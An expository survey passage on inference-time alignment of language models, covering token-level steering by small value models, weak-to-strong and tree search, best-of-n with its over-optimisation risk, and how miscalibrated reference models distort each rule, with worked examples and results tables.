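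In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the method to models that answer questions about images. They use a 1.5B-parameter reward model to guide generators with 7B or more parameters. To create preference pairs without human raters, they have the generator describe several altered versions of an image and merge the descriptions, then treat the merged answer as better than the ordinary one. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with about 7 hours or more for methods that retrain the 7B generator.

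### Steering only at uncertain tokens

If the scores are noisy, applying them at every token may do harm where the generator was already right. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies them only where the generator is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p(v) · log p(v), which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a value model scores the ten most probable tokens and the rule tilts their probabilities. Otherwise, the rule leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged.

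The best threshold was usually around 1.0. The generator in the four-token example has an entropy of 1.14, which is above this threshold and would trigger steering. Nudging also intervenes where the generator is uncertain, but it replaces words instead of adjusting the generator's probabilities.

Hu and colleagues also changed how the value model learns. A common method trains the model to predict the same final reward from every prefix of an answer. They found that this produces nearly identical values after the first few tokens, which are of little use for choosing between candidates. They instead trained the model so that only the average of its values across an answer had to match the final reward. When they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" halfway through answers, a 1.7B model trained this way gave the phrase values 4.8 standard deviations below those of the surrounding text,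 compared with 1.3 under the common method.

The next table compares sources of the score when every token is steered, using one test with harmful requests and one with ordinary requests. A reward model graded the answers, and higher grades are better.

| Generator and requests | No steering | ARGS | Value model, usual training | Value model, average matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
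| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS made Qwen's answers to ordinary requests much worse, as one might expect if a reward model for whole answers scores partial ones unreliably. The new training did best throughout. This is surprising in theory, because matching only the average leaves the value of each prefix as undetermined as in Rashid and colleagues' theorem, since the value of the complete answer can offset any error in the values of the partial ones. The networks seem to learn useful values even though the training objective doesn't require it.

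Hu and colleagues then used the better value model to compare steering every token with steering only the uncertain ones. The last column shows results for the developers' own tuned version of each model.

| Generator and requests | Alone | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 7.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 4.20 |
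| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 17.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 10.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 4.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 11.06 |

Selective steering lost very little on harmful requests and did better on ordinary ones with Qwen. Across the experiments, results usually peaked when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Harmful requests needed more steering because the generator was more uncertain when answering them. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random worked worse, so it matters which tokens are steered as well as how many. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones.

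The size of the gains depends on which model grades the answers. The reward model that graded these answers comes from the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards. When GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10, scores on harmful requests also improved greatly. But for Qwen3-4B on ordinary requests, steering every token barely changed the score, from 7.17 to 7.18, and selective steering raised it modestly, to 7.69.

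Hu and colleagues also tested value models smaller than the generator, using a 4B model to guide Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and a 3B model to guide Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller models still steered effectively, and the best results often came from steering an even smaller share of tokens than with value models the same size as the generator. This may be because a stronger generator needs less correction, so extra steering mostly adds the small model's errors. However, the generator was at most 3.5 times the size of the value model, compared with ten times in GenARM's test with a 70B generator.

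Selective steering also saves computation. If the value model is as large as the generator, scoring ten candidates at every token takes about ten times the generator's computation. Steering only 20% of tokens reduces this to about twice. The drawback, as with Nudging, is that tokens the generator predicts with high confidence go unchecked, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tokens can strongly affect the rest of the answer.

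## When is it better to choose among candidate passages than to alter each token?

A second model can also select the best of several candidate passages after the generator has written them. This check covers every token, including those to which the generator assigned high probability.

### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou and colleagues score the candidates with two small models, one tuned and one untuned. Their method, weak-to-strong search, works as follows:

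1. The search keeps W unfinished answers, which at the start contain only the prompt.
2. The generator writes K continuations of each one, every continuation L tokens long.
3. Each small model computes the log-probability of every extended answer, and the search subtracts the untuned model's figure from the tuned model's.
4. The search keeps the W answers with the highest log-probability ratios and returns to step 2. When all of them are complete, it outputs the one with the highest ratio.

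Best-of-n is the special case in which each chunk is a complete answer. The generator writes n answers, and the search picks one. Shorter chunks let the search drop a bad beginning before the generator writes the rest.

Step 3 scores unfinished answers, and reward models built for complete answers often score these badly. In theory the ratio has an advantage, because a well-tuned model gives more probability to beginnings that lead to good endings. With a perfectly tuned model, the log ratio in the two-token example is log(0.375/0.5) = −0.29 for X and log(0.625/0.5) = 0.22 for Y, so Y scores higher before either answer is finished. But a ratio from a small pair of models reflects how the small tuned model would continue, and the generator may continue differently.

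Zhou and colleagues first used a pair of 124M GPT-2 models to steer generators of up to 8B parameters. The search clearly beat both best-of-n and the proxy-tuning formula at summarising forum posts. The formula did better at writing positive film reviews, provided the models shared a vocabulary and the formula's strength was well chosen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing a review's tone mostly means swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. The best settings fit this explanation, since reviews improved most with very short chunks and summaries with medium ones.

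They then steered models already tuned to follow instructions. The guides were Zephyr, a 7B model, and its untuned version. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Best-of-n and the search sampled the same number of candidates at a time.

| Generator | Alone | Proxy-tuning formula | Best-of-n | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
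| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | not possible | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | not possible | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | not possible | 19.6 | 20.1 |

Zephyr alone won only 13.2% of comparisons and its untuned version 7.5%, yet using them as guides improved a 70B model that won 34.4% on its own. Guiding the same model with a pair from the Tulu 2 family raised its win rate to 39.1%, although the tuned and untuned guides won only 9.5% and 9.0% themselves. A guide can evidently rank two answers correctly even when it couldn't generate either.

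These results date from 2024, and the gains are modest. With 805 prompts, a difference of one or two points could be chance, but the search beat best-of-n in all ten combinations of generator and guide, so its advantage is probably real. With the Zephyr pair, best-of-n alone produced much of the improvement. It raised Llama 3 70B's score by 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the search.

### Why raw likelihood misleads

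Picking the passage to which the tuned model gives the highest probability can go wrong, as the following example shows. Candidate 2 is longer than candidate 1.

| | Tuned log-probability | Untuned log-probability | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | −16 | −20 | 4 |

Choosing by raw likelihood gives candidate 1, while choosing by the ratio gives candidate 2. Tuning made candidate 1 about 3 times as likely and candidate 2 about 55 times as likely, so candidate 2 is a much better example of what the tuning encouraged. Its raw likelihood is lower partly because it has more tokens, each of which lowers the likelihood.

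Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this penalty but can overcorrect. *LBR* (2026) studied models that recommend products by writing out their names. Long names often contain many easily predicted tokens, which raise the average, so dividing by length favoured long names.

Besides its problem with length, raw likelihood is a poor way to choose between a model's answers to the same question. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) sampled 32 answers to each question and compared each answer's probability with whether it was correct. Among answers to the same question, the average correlation between the two was about zero on five of six benchmarks, the exception being a set of maths problems. Across different questions, though, more probable answers were usually correct more often, so a model's likelihood may help to show which questions it can answer. Zhou and colleagues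 saw something similar when they searched for text to which the generator itself assigned the highest likelihood, which changed the four Llama models' win rates by at most one point in either direction.

The log-probability ratio is also a sum over tokens, so it has its own length problem. *LaSeR* (2025) plotted the ratio for 32 solutions to one competition maths problem and found that it rose with length in every case. Since wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, the ratio can favour wrong answers. *Limite 1B* (2026) removes this bias from its training objective by averaging the ratio over the tokens. In the example, if candidate 1 has 10 tokens and candidate 2 has 50, the averages are 0.10 and 0.08, and candidate 1 again ranks first. Weak-to-strong search avoids much of this problem because it mostly compares chunks of equal length, but it still compares answers that finish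 early with longer ones.

### Searching a tree of passages

Weak-to-strong search can't return to a beginning it has discarded. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this method with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a chunk of text. The search repeatedly picks a branch, has the generator extend it in several ways, and scores the results with the small pair's log-probability ratio. It favors branches with high scores, text to which the generator assigns high probability, and points where the generator is uncertain, and it gives lower priority to branches it has already visited often. At the end, it ranks the complete answers from the best branches by their ratios.

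The table shows a separate reward model's scores for summaries of forum posts. The guides were again 124M GPT-2 models, and the tuned one scored only 0.12 by itself.

| Generator | Alone | Best-of-n | Weak-to-strong search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
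| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

Tree search improved all six generators, whereas best-of-n made three worse and weak-to-strong search made two worse. The comparison somewhat favours tree search because Ding and colleagues reported its best result from several settings, but kept the settings for weak-to-strong search fixed.

The search rates a branch by the best continuation found so far. Programs that play games usually use the average of what follows instead, because an opponent chooses some of the moves, but this search has no opponent. Switching to the average cut Llama 3 8B's score from 2.18 to 1.46, while ignoring the generator's uncertainty cut it only to 2.12.

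Tree search can't make up for an unsuitable guide. On general instructions, tree search guided by a pair of 0.5B Qwen models lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 1.45 to 1.14. With the same guides, weak-to-strong search lowered the score of a preference-trained Tulu 2 model from 0.52 to −0.47.

### Drafting passages with a small model

Generating many candidates with a large model is slow. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* has a small model write them instead, one reasoning step at a time. A separate reward model rates each step from 0 to 1, and the method adjusts the rating:

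score = reward + (1/β) · log(p_large/p_small).

The second term corrects for the candidates coming from the small model. It lowers the score of steps to which the large model assigns a lower likelihood than the small model does. The method then draws one step with probability proportional to exp(β · score) and accepts it if its score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model generates a new set of candidates, and the method draws one of those according to the reward alone.

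With the β of 20 used in the experiments, a step with a reward of 0.8 and a log-probability of −8 under the small model scores 0.6 and passes if its log-probability under the large model is −12, but scores 0.4 and fails if it is −16. The method can therefore reject a correct step only because the large model would have worded it differently.

In one test, a 1.7B model drafted 16 candidates at a time for a 14B model. The method accepted 91.5% of the drafted steps and took about 33 seconds per problem, compared with 45 seconds when the 14B model wrote all the candidates. Accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. Across the tests, the method was clearly more accurate than choosing only among the small model's steps. However, it relied mostly on a 7B reward model to judge steps, so the results provide little evidence about how well likelihoods alone can pick good ones.

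A theorem guarantees that the version without the fallback approaches the ideal tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows. But at a β of 20, it guarantees a KL divergence below 1 only with more than 10¹⁷ candidates, so it can't explain good results with 16 candidates.

### More candidates find more of the score's errors

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent passage, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the score overrates. Suppose a flaw in the score causes one passage in 100 to be chosen whenever it is in the pool. The chance that the pool contains such a passage is 4% with 4 candidates, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. When the chosen passage's score keeps rising as the pool grows but its real quality falls, the problem is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

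Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with demonstrating this for best-of-n in 2023. Their own analysis covers random errors. Suppose one candidate is right, the others are wrong, the right one is better by Δ, and the score has random errors with standard deviation σ. The best-scoring of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gets a lucky bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This bonus exceeds Δ once the pool is larger than

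1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

The limit is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is 2σ, and 91 if Δ is 3σ. Making the score more accurate therefore helps far more than adding candidates.

Dalal and colleagues tested choosing among candidate reasoning steps on 5,975 reasoning questions, using three models of 7B to 8B parameters. They scored candidates either by the model's own average log-probability per token or with a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps. Increasing the number of candidates per step from one to 16 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points with the reward model. With log-probability, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen and fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, although Llama's results varied so much between runs that its fall could be chance.

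The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that only one candidate is right however large the pool, when a larger pool usually contains more right answers. If the scoring errors are purely random, picking the candidate with the top score is never worse on average than picking at random. Any real fall in accuracy must therefore come from scores that are systematically too high for some wrong steps, as in the example with the flaw.

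### Softer selection and tempering

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws a candidate with probability proportional to exp(β · score) instead of always taking the top one. This makes a single overrated candidate less likely to win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at each decision. A moderate β gave better outcomes than always taking the top score, but no single value was best for both safety and task success under every kind of error. Another remedy is to combine several reward models. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), this reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, and running several models takes a lot of compute.

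Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also adjust the generator's temperature. Their target distribution is

p_new(y) ∝ p_gen(y)^α · exp(β · r(y)),

where r(y) is the score of passage y. Setting α to 1 gives the usual tilted distribution, and a higher α gives more weight to passages the generator itself finds likely. Since the candidates already come from the generator, the method draws one with probability proportional to exp((α − 1) · log p_gen(y) + β · r(y)).

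Suppose the generator's log-probabilities for the two candidates with ratios of 1 and 4 are −12 and −15. With β at 1, candidate 2 is chosen 95% of the time at α = 1, 82% at α = 1.5 and 50% at α = 2. Raising α thus limits how much a high score can increase the chance of choosing a passage that is unlikely under the generator.

The sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) can combine any number of models, each with its own weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino set the weights using 200 questions with known answers. They tested SLOP on grade-school maths with four small models, using each in turn as the generator and all four as judges. To limit length bias, they averaged each judge's log-probability over the tokens. The table gives accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-n column gives the accuracy of whichever judge, or unweighted sum of judges, did best.

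| Generator | Alone | Best-of-n | Calibrated weights, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration added 1 to 3 points to best-of-n for the three weaker generators and nothing for Phi-3.5-mini, by far the strongest. The large gains came mostly from having a strong model judge weaker models' answers. When Gemma was the generator, for example, Phi's weight was more than three times any other model's. Weaker judges helped Phi much less, and overseeing a stronger model involves this harder case.

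For Gemma and Qwen2, calibration gave the generator's own likelihood a negative weight. This fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that a model's likelihood is a weak indicator of which of its answers is right, and it means that raising α isn't always a useful safeguard. Calibration also requires questions with checkable answers.

### What each method needs from the generator

Choosing among passages can work with text alone and without a shared vocabulary, but some newer methods also need the large model's probabilities.

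| Method | What it needs from the large model |
|---|---|
| Rules that alter each token | Next-token probabilities at every step |
| Best-of-n with a small pair | Complete answers as text |
| Weak-to-strong search | Text, and the ability to continue an unfinished answer |
| W2S-AlignTree | Its most probable next tokens and their probabilities |
| Guided speculative inference | The log-probability of steps another model wrote |
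| Tempered selection | The log-probability of its own answers |

Weak-to-strong search could therefore steer GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct through OpenAI's interface. The service reprocessed the whole prefix with each request, so Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens instead of 30 to limit costs.

Commercial services may return full probabilities, only those of the top few tokens, or none, depending on the model. The top few can be enough for a multiple-choice question, where only the answer letters matter, or for Nudging, which checks whether the top token's probability is below a threshold. They aren't enough for exact proxy-tuning, which can promote a token outside the top few. Best-of-n with a pair of small models still works when a service returns only text.

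## What happens when the reference model's probabilities are wrong?

How much harm a bad reference model does depends on the steering rule as well as on the error. Choosing among passages works as long as better passages get higher scores. Proxy-tuning multiplies the generator's probabilities by numbers from the reference pair, so the size of each number matters too.

### Calibration and its faults

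A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. About 70% of the tokens to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 should turn out to be the actual next token. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) measures miscalibration by subtracting the assigned probability from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averaging. The result is negative for an overconfident model and positive for an underconfident one. For example, a model that assigns 0.9 and is right 70% of the time scores −0.2.

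An overconfident or underconfident reference model may still rank the tokens correctly. It is worse if the model gives a high probability to the wrong token, which can happen when the prefix is unlike anything the model would have written. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on average is wrong on one in 20 of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence, and those errors may all fall on the same kind of prefix.

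Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a model that was overconfident on one group of inputs, underconfident on another and accurate on a third. The usual chart of stated probability against accuracy looked nearly perfect because the opposite errors cancelled. They then examined twelve language models on four benchmarks and found similar hidden differences between groups in many, but not all, model-benchmark pairs.

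### How post-training changes calibration

Pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so pretraining tends to remove the error. Training on preferences or rewards doesn't push the model towards calibration in this way.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Untuned models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Models tuned to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the untuned one and the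 one trained only to imitate examples were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training.

Step-by-step written reasoning instead made untuned models underconfident on grade-school maths. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

These results suggest that post-training affects a reference model's calibration more than small size does. They also expose a weakness in proxy-tuning. The untuned small model is probably well calibrated and the tuned one overconfident, so subtracting the untuned model's logits from the tuned model's leaves the overconfidence in the difference. When the log-probability ratio is treated as a reward, this isn't an error, because the extra confidence is part of what training changed. But it can still make the generator too confident where its uncertainty was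 justified.

The conversation format may also contribute to miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes part of the miscalibration to how instruction-tuned models assess their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. In steering, the reference model usually reads the generator's text as its own reply, so it may be too confident in that text.

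Calibration can also change in the course of an answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one 7B model in three ways on the same collection of maths problems and measured how peaked its next-token distributions were:

- **Imitating a larger model's correct solutions.** Right solutions had higher confidence than wrong ones for most of their length.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at the start, but separated them well later.
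- **On-policy distillation.** In this method the model writes solutions and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities on them. Early confidence was informative, but later the wrong solutions had higher confidence than the right ones.

Applying the same correction to the whole answer wouldn't work for the distilled model, because its confidence is a good sign early in the answer but a bad sign later.

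Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's token-level confidence as the reward and reports better calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions, with no loss of accuracy.

### How errors pass through each rule

When a rule adds logits, an error in one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(α × error), where α is the steering strength. An error of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 at α = 1 and by 55 at α = 2, the value DExperts used. The table shows how various faults in the small models affect proxy-tuning in the four-token example.

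| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Proxy-tuning with the original pair | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Tuned model overconfident (temperature 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Tuned model underconfident (temperature 2) | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Both small models overconfident (temperature 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Tuned model's logit for D too high by 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

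Sharpening the tuned model to a temperature of 0.5 does not change how it ranks the tokens, but it cuts A's combined probability from 0.14 to 0.04, even though the generator gave A 0.50. If the two models' probabilities were averaged instead, the same sharpening would lower A only from 0.30 to 0.26.

Underconfidence more than doubles D's probability relative to the generator alone, though it looks milder in the table. A real vocabulary can contain over 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely, and a tuned model with a flattened distribution would raise the probabilities of many of them at once. A search for high-scoring passages could also favor odd continuations because such a model gives them too much probability.

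The subtraction in proxy-tuning cancels an error only if the error adds the same amount to a token's logit in both small models. If both models give the token a logit that is 2 too high, the difference is still correct. Shared overconfidence doesn't cancel. Halving the temperature doubles every logit in both models, so the difference between them also doubles, which has the same effect as raising α from 1 to 2.

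A higher α gives more weight to both the small pair's skill and its errors. *ProxyThinker* (2025) used a 7B visual reasoning model to steer a 32B model and tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.5. As α approached 1.5, the large model's performance moved towards that of the 7B model alone.

Contrastive decoding subtracts the amateur model's logits, so an error in one of them shifts that token's probability in the opposite direction. At β = 0.5, the strength O'Brien and Lewis used for reasoning, an amateur logit that is 2 too low multiplies the token's odds by 2.7, provided the token passes the plausibility cutoff.

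In exact speculative decoding, the output follows the target model's distribution, so a model's errors affect the output only if that model is the target. When the sharpened small model is the target, A appears only 2% of the time. When it is the draft, its errors only slow generation, by lowering the acceptance rate from 60% to 47%.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so doubling every score changes nothing. Soft selection also depends on the size of the scores. For the two candidates with log-probability ratios of 1 and 4, doubling both ratios raises the higher-scoring one's chance of being selected from 95% to 99.8%. Sharpening a model token by token can also change the ranking of whole passages, because the effect on each token depends on the distribution at that point.

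A score that is informative on average may still be a poor way to choose a single answer. Li, Du and colleagues compared the most common answer among many solutions with the answer from the most confident solution. Choosing the most confident solution lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 47.2% for the model trained by imitation and from 58.5% to 53.2% for the distilled model. It made little difference for the model trained by reinforcement learning (57.4% against 56.9%), but a vote among the most confident tenth of that model's solutions reached 62.8%. Each model scored its own solutions in these tests, so a separate reference model might do better or worse.

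### Unfamiliar prefixes

A reference model has to continue text that another model wrote, as does the larger model in on-policy distillation, where researchers have studied the problem most closely. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models part of a weaker model's solution to a competition maths problem and measured how often each model reached the right answer. They then trained each model to continue from such partial solutions, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

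| Share of the solution already written | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B after training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its accuracy when it started from half of another model's solution. Unfamiliar wording may explain only part of this, because the prefixes also contained mistakes. The model that wrote them scored just 12.5% on its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison with prefixes from the same model. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a clear difference between right and wrong solutions. When the solution was wrong, accuracy fell markedly as the prefix got longer.

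These experiments don't cover weak-to-strong steering, where the prefix comes from a stronger model and so should contain fewer mistakes but may be harder for the reference model to follow. They also measure whether a model can finish a solution, which is a different skill from scoring the solution's tokens.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7B model that got stuck repeating itself. Its 7B teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probabilities, despite having had larger-scale reasoning training. Once the loop was in the prefix, more repetition was a good prediction, even though the text had become worthless. A reference model that scores one token at a time can therefore give a high probability to every token of a bad answer.

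The gap between the two models' log-probabilities also varied more widely later in the text. Fu and colleagues suspect that sharply peaked distributions make this worse, because a small disagreement can then produce a very large log-probability ratio. Some of the error arose because the two models split text into tokens differently. The student wrote the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher splits it differently and gave the first of them a low probability. Leaving such special tokens out of training raised the student's average maths score from 36.4% to 40.7%.

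A reference model can also be confidently wrong when the right answer is unusual. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses one model's log-probabilities to judge the actions of another model that calls software tools. The method fails when a correct call needs an unusual argument, because the scoring model gives a higher probability to a generic call with default values.

### Good and bad guides

In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) studied how much the choice of guide matters in Nudging, a method in which a small model supplies the next words wherever the generator's confidence is low. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks, with guides of 1B to 1.7B parameters and untuned generators of 8B or 9B.

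Some pairs of guide and generator failed badly. The Qwen guide made the Qwen generator worse on all the benchmarks and had mixed results with the other generators. The Llama and Gemma guides worked about equally well with generators from their own families and from others.

Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks, and results were generally poor when the guide supplied more than 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad suggestion makes the generator's next predictions uncertain, which triggers further suggestions. One poor guide may also account for much of this pattern, since the Qwen guide intervened often on every task and there were only nine pairs per benchmark.

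Gan and colleagues found no evidence that the failures came from a mismatch between the models' preferred tokens. They measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the generator's 50 most probable tokens, and this overlap didn't correlate significantly with performance on any benchmark. But the test could have missed a moderate effect, because with nine pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant.

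Limiting the number of interventions lowered accuracy. The next table gives accuracy on 100 grade-school maths questions, including for a version that stopped using guidance once the guide had intervened on more than 15% of tokens.

| Guide and generator | Generator alone | Nudging | Nudging with a 15% cap | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11 | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32 | 54 | 46 | 56 |
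| Gemma guiding Llama | 11 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32 | 67 | 58 | 67 |

Even the weakest pair did better than the generator alone, so a cap that discards good suggestions along with bad ones will lose some of that improvement. Frequent intervention seems to be more a sign of poor guidance than a cause of poor results. Operators could still use it as a warning, because they can measure it on a few prompts without knowing the right answers.

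The last column shows Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn. Where the generator's top probability is below 0.4, it averages the two models' distributions and takes the most probable token. The guide's weight in the average is

p_guide / (p_guide + p_gen) + 0.1 · p_gen(t),

up to a maximum of 1, where p_guide and p_gen are the two models' top probabilities and t is the guide's top token. A more confident guide therefore gets more weight.

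BlendIn's gains over Nudging mostly disappeared on the full benchmarks. It matched Nudging on maths for all three pairs tested, and scored at most one point higher on misleading questions and two points higher on safety prompts. These differences were all well within the margin of error. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. With Llama guiding Gemma, Nudging scored 10% on the sample of safety prompts and 90% on the full set.

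BlendIn also doesn't protect against confident errors by the guide. Suppose the generator's top probability is just under 0.4. If the guide puts all its probability on one token, the formula gives the guide a weight of at least 0.71. Any token with a guide probability above about 63% will win, regardless of the generator's probabilities. Blending can therefore change the result only when the guide's top probability is about 63% or lower.

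### Letting a supervisor act only when it is confident

A guide's uncertainty can also determine whether it intervenes. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a supervisor network of only about 4 million parameters, taken from an earlier method called MARA. The supervisor reads the generator's internal state and outputs the probabilities of accepting and rejecting the proposed token. If it rejects the token, the generator uses its next most probable token instead. The supervisor isn't a reference model in the usual sense, because it gives no likelihoods for text, but it raises the same problem of when to rely on a weak model's probabilities.

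MARA consults the supervisor at every token. Zhu and colleagues found that, for all kinds of prompts, the supervisor's entropy on most tokens was close to 0.69, the maximum for two options. This means it gave both options nearly equal probability.

TUSA measures the supervisor's confidence as 0.69 minus its entropy. A 60–40 split gives a confidence of 0.02, while a 95–5 split gives 0.49. TUSA multiplies this by a measure of how rare the proposed token is across a large collection of documents, so that words like "the" seldom trigger a check. The supervisor can act only if the result exceeds a set multiple of the product's average over the last ten tokens. This left about half of the tokens unsupervised.

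Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with MARA on five generators with 3B to 8B parameters. Another model judged the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer won only if it was better on both. On three sets of safety prompts, TUSA's win rate minus its loss rate ranged from −1.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

Restricting the supervisor clearly made answers more helpful, but with the Mistral models it also let more harmful text through, which these totals don't show. In the best case, with Mistral 7B v0.1, TUSA led MARA by 36.2 points on helpfulness but trailed it by 5.5 on harmlessness. Across three Mistral models and three sets of prompts, TUSA trailed on harmlessness in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 19.6 points. With the two Llama models, it led on harmlessness in five of six.

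The choice of tokens did matter, since TUSA beat a version that supervised the same share of tokens at random by an average of 6 to 12 points on the three safety sets. However, much of the benefit came from the rarity measure. Across six threshold settings, TUSA beat MARA by 4.5 to 11 points when it used both rarity and confidence, but by only 0 to 4.5 points when it used confidence alone. Rarity is a crude guide to importance, because common words such as "not" and "never" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues reply that a confident enough supervisor can still act on these words.

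### Why confident errors are hard to catch

Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for poor calibration, adjusts a model's temperature to fit examples with known answers. It works well for uniform overconfidence. In the four-token example, dividing the sharpened tuned model's logits by 2 restores the original distribution exactly. But temperature scaling can't change which token ranks first, so a wrong token at the top stays there. A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence on some inputs and underconfidence on others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that in badly miscalibrated regions, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a more flexible curve to the stated probabilities, were both less effective than a correction based on the type of input.

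If a method steers whenever the reference model is confident, the reference model's confident errors will also steer the generator. Nudging steers only when the generator is unsure, which protects the tokens the generator is confident about. It doesn't protect the tokens the generator is unsure about, which are the ones steering is meant to improve.

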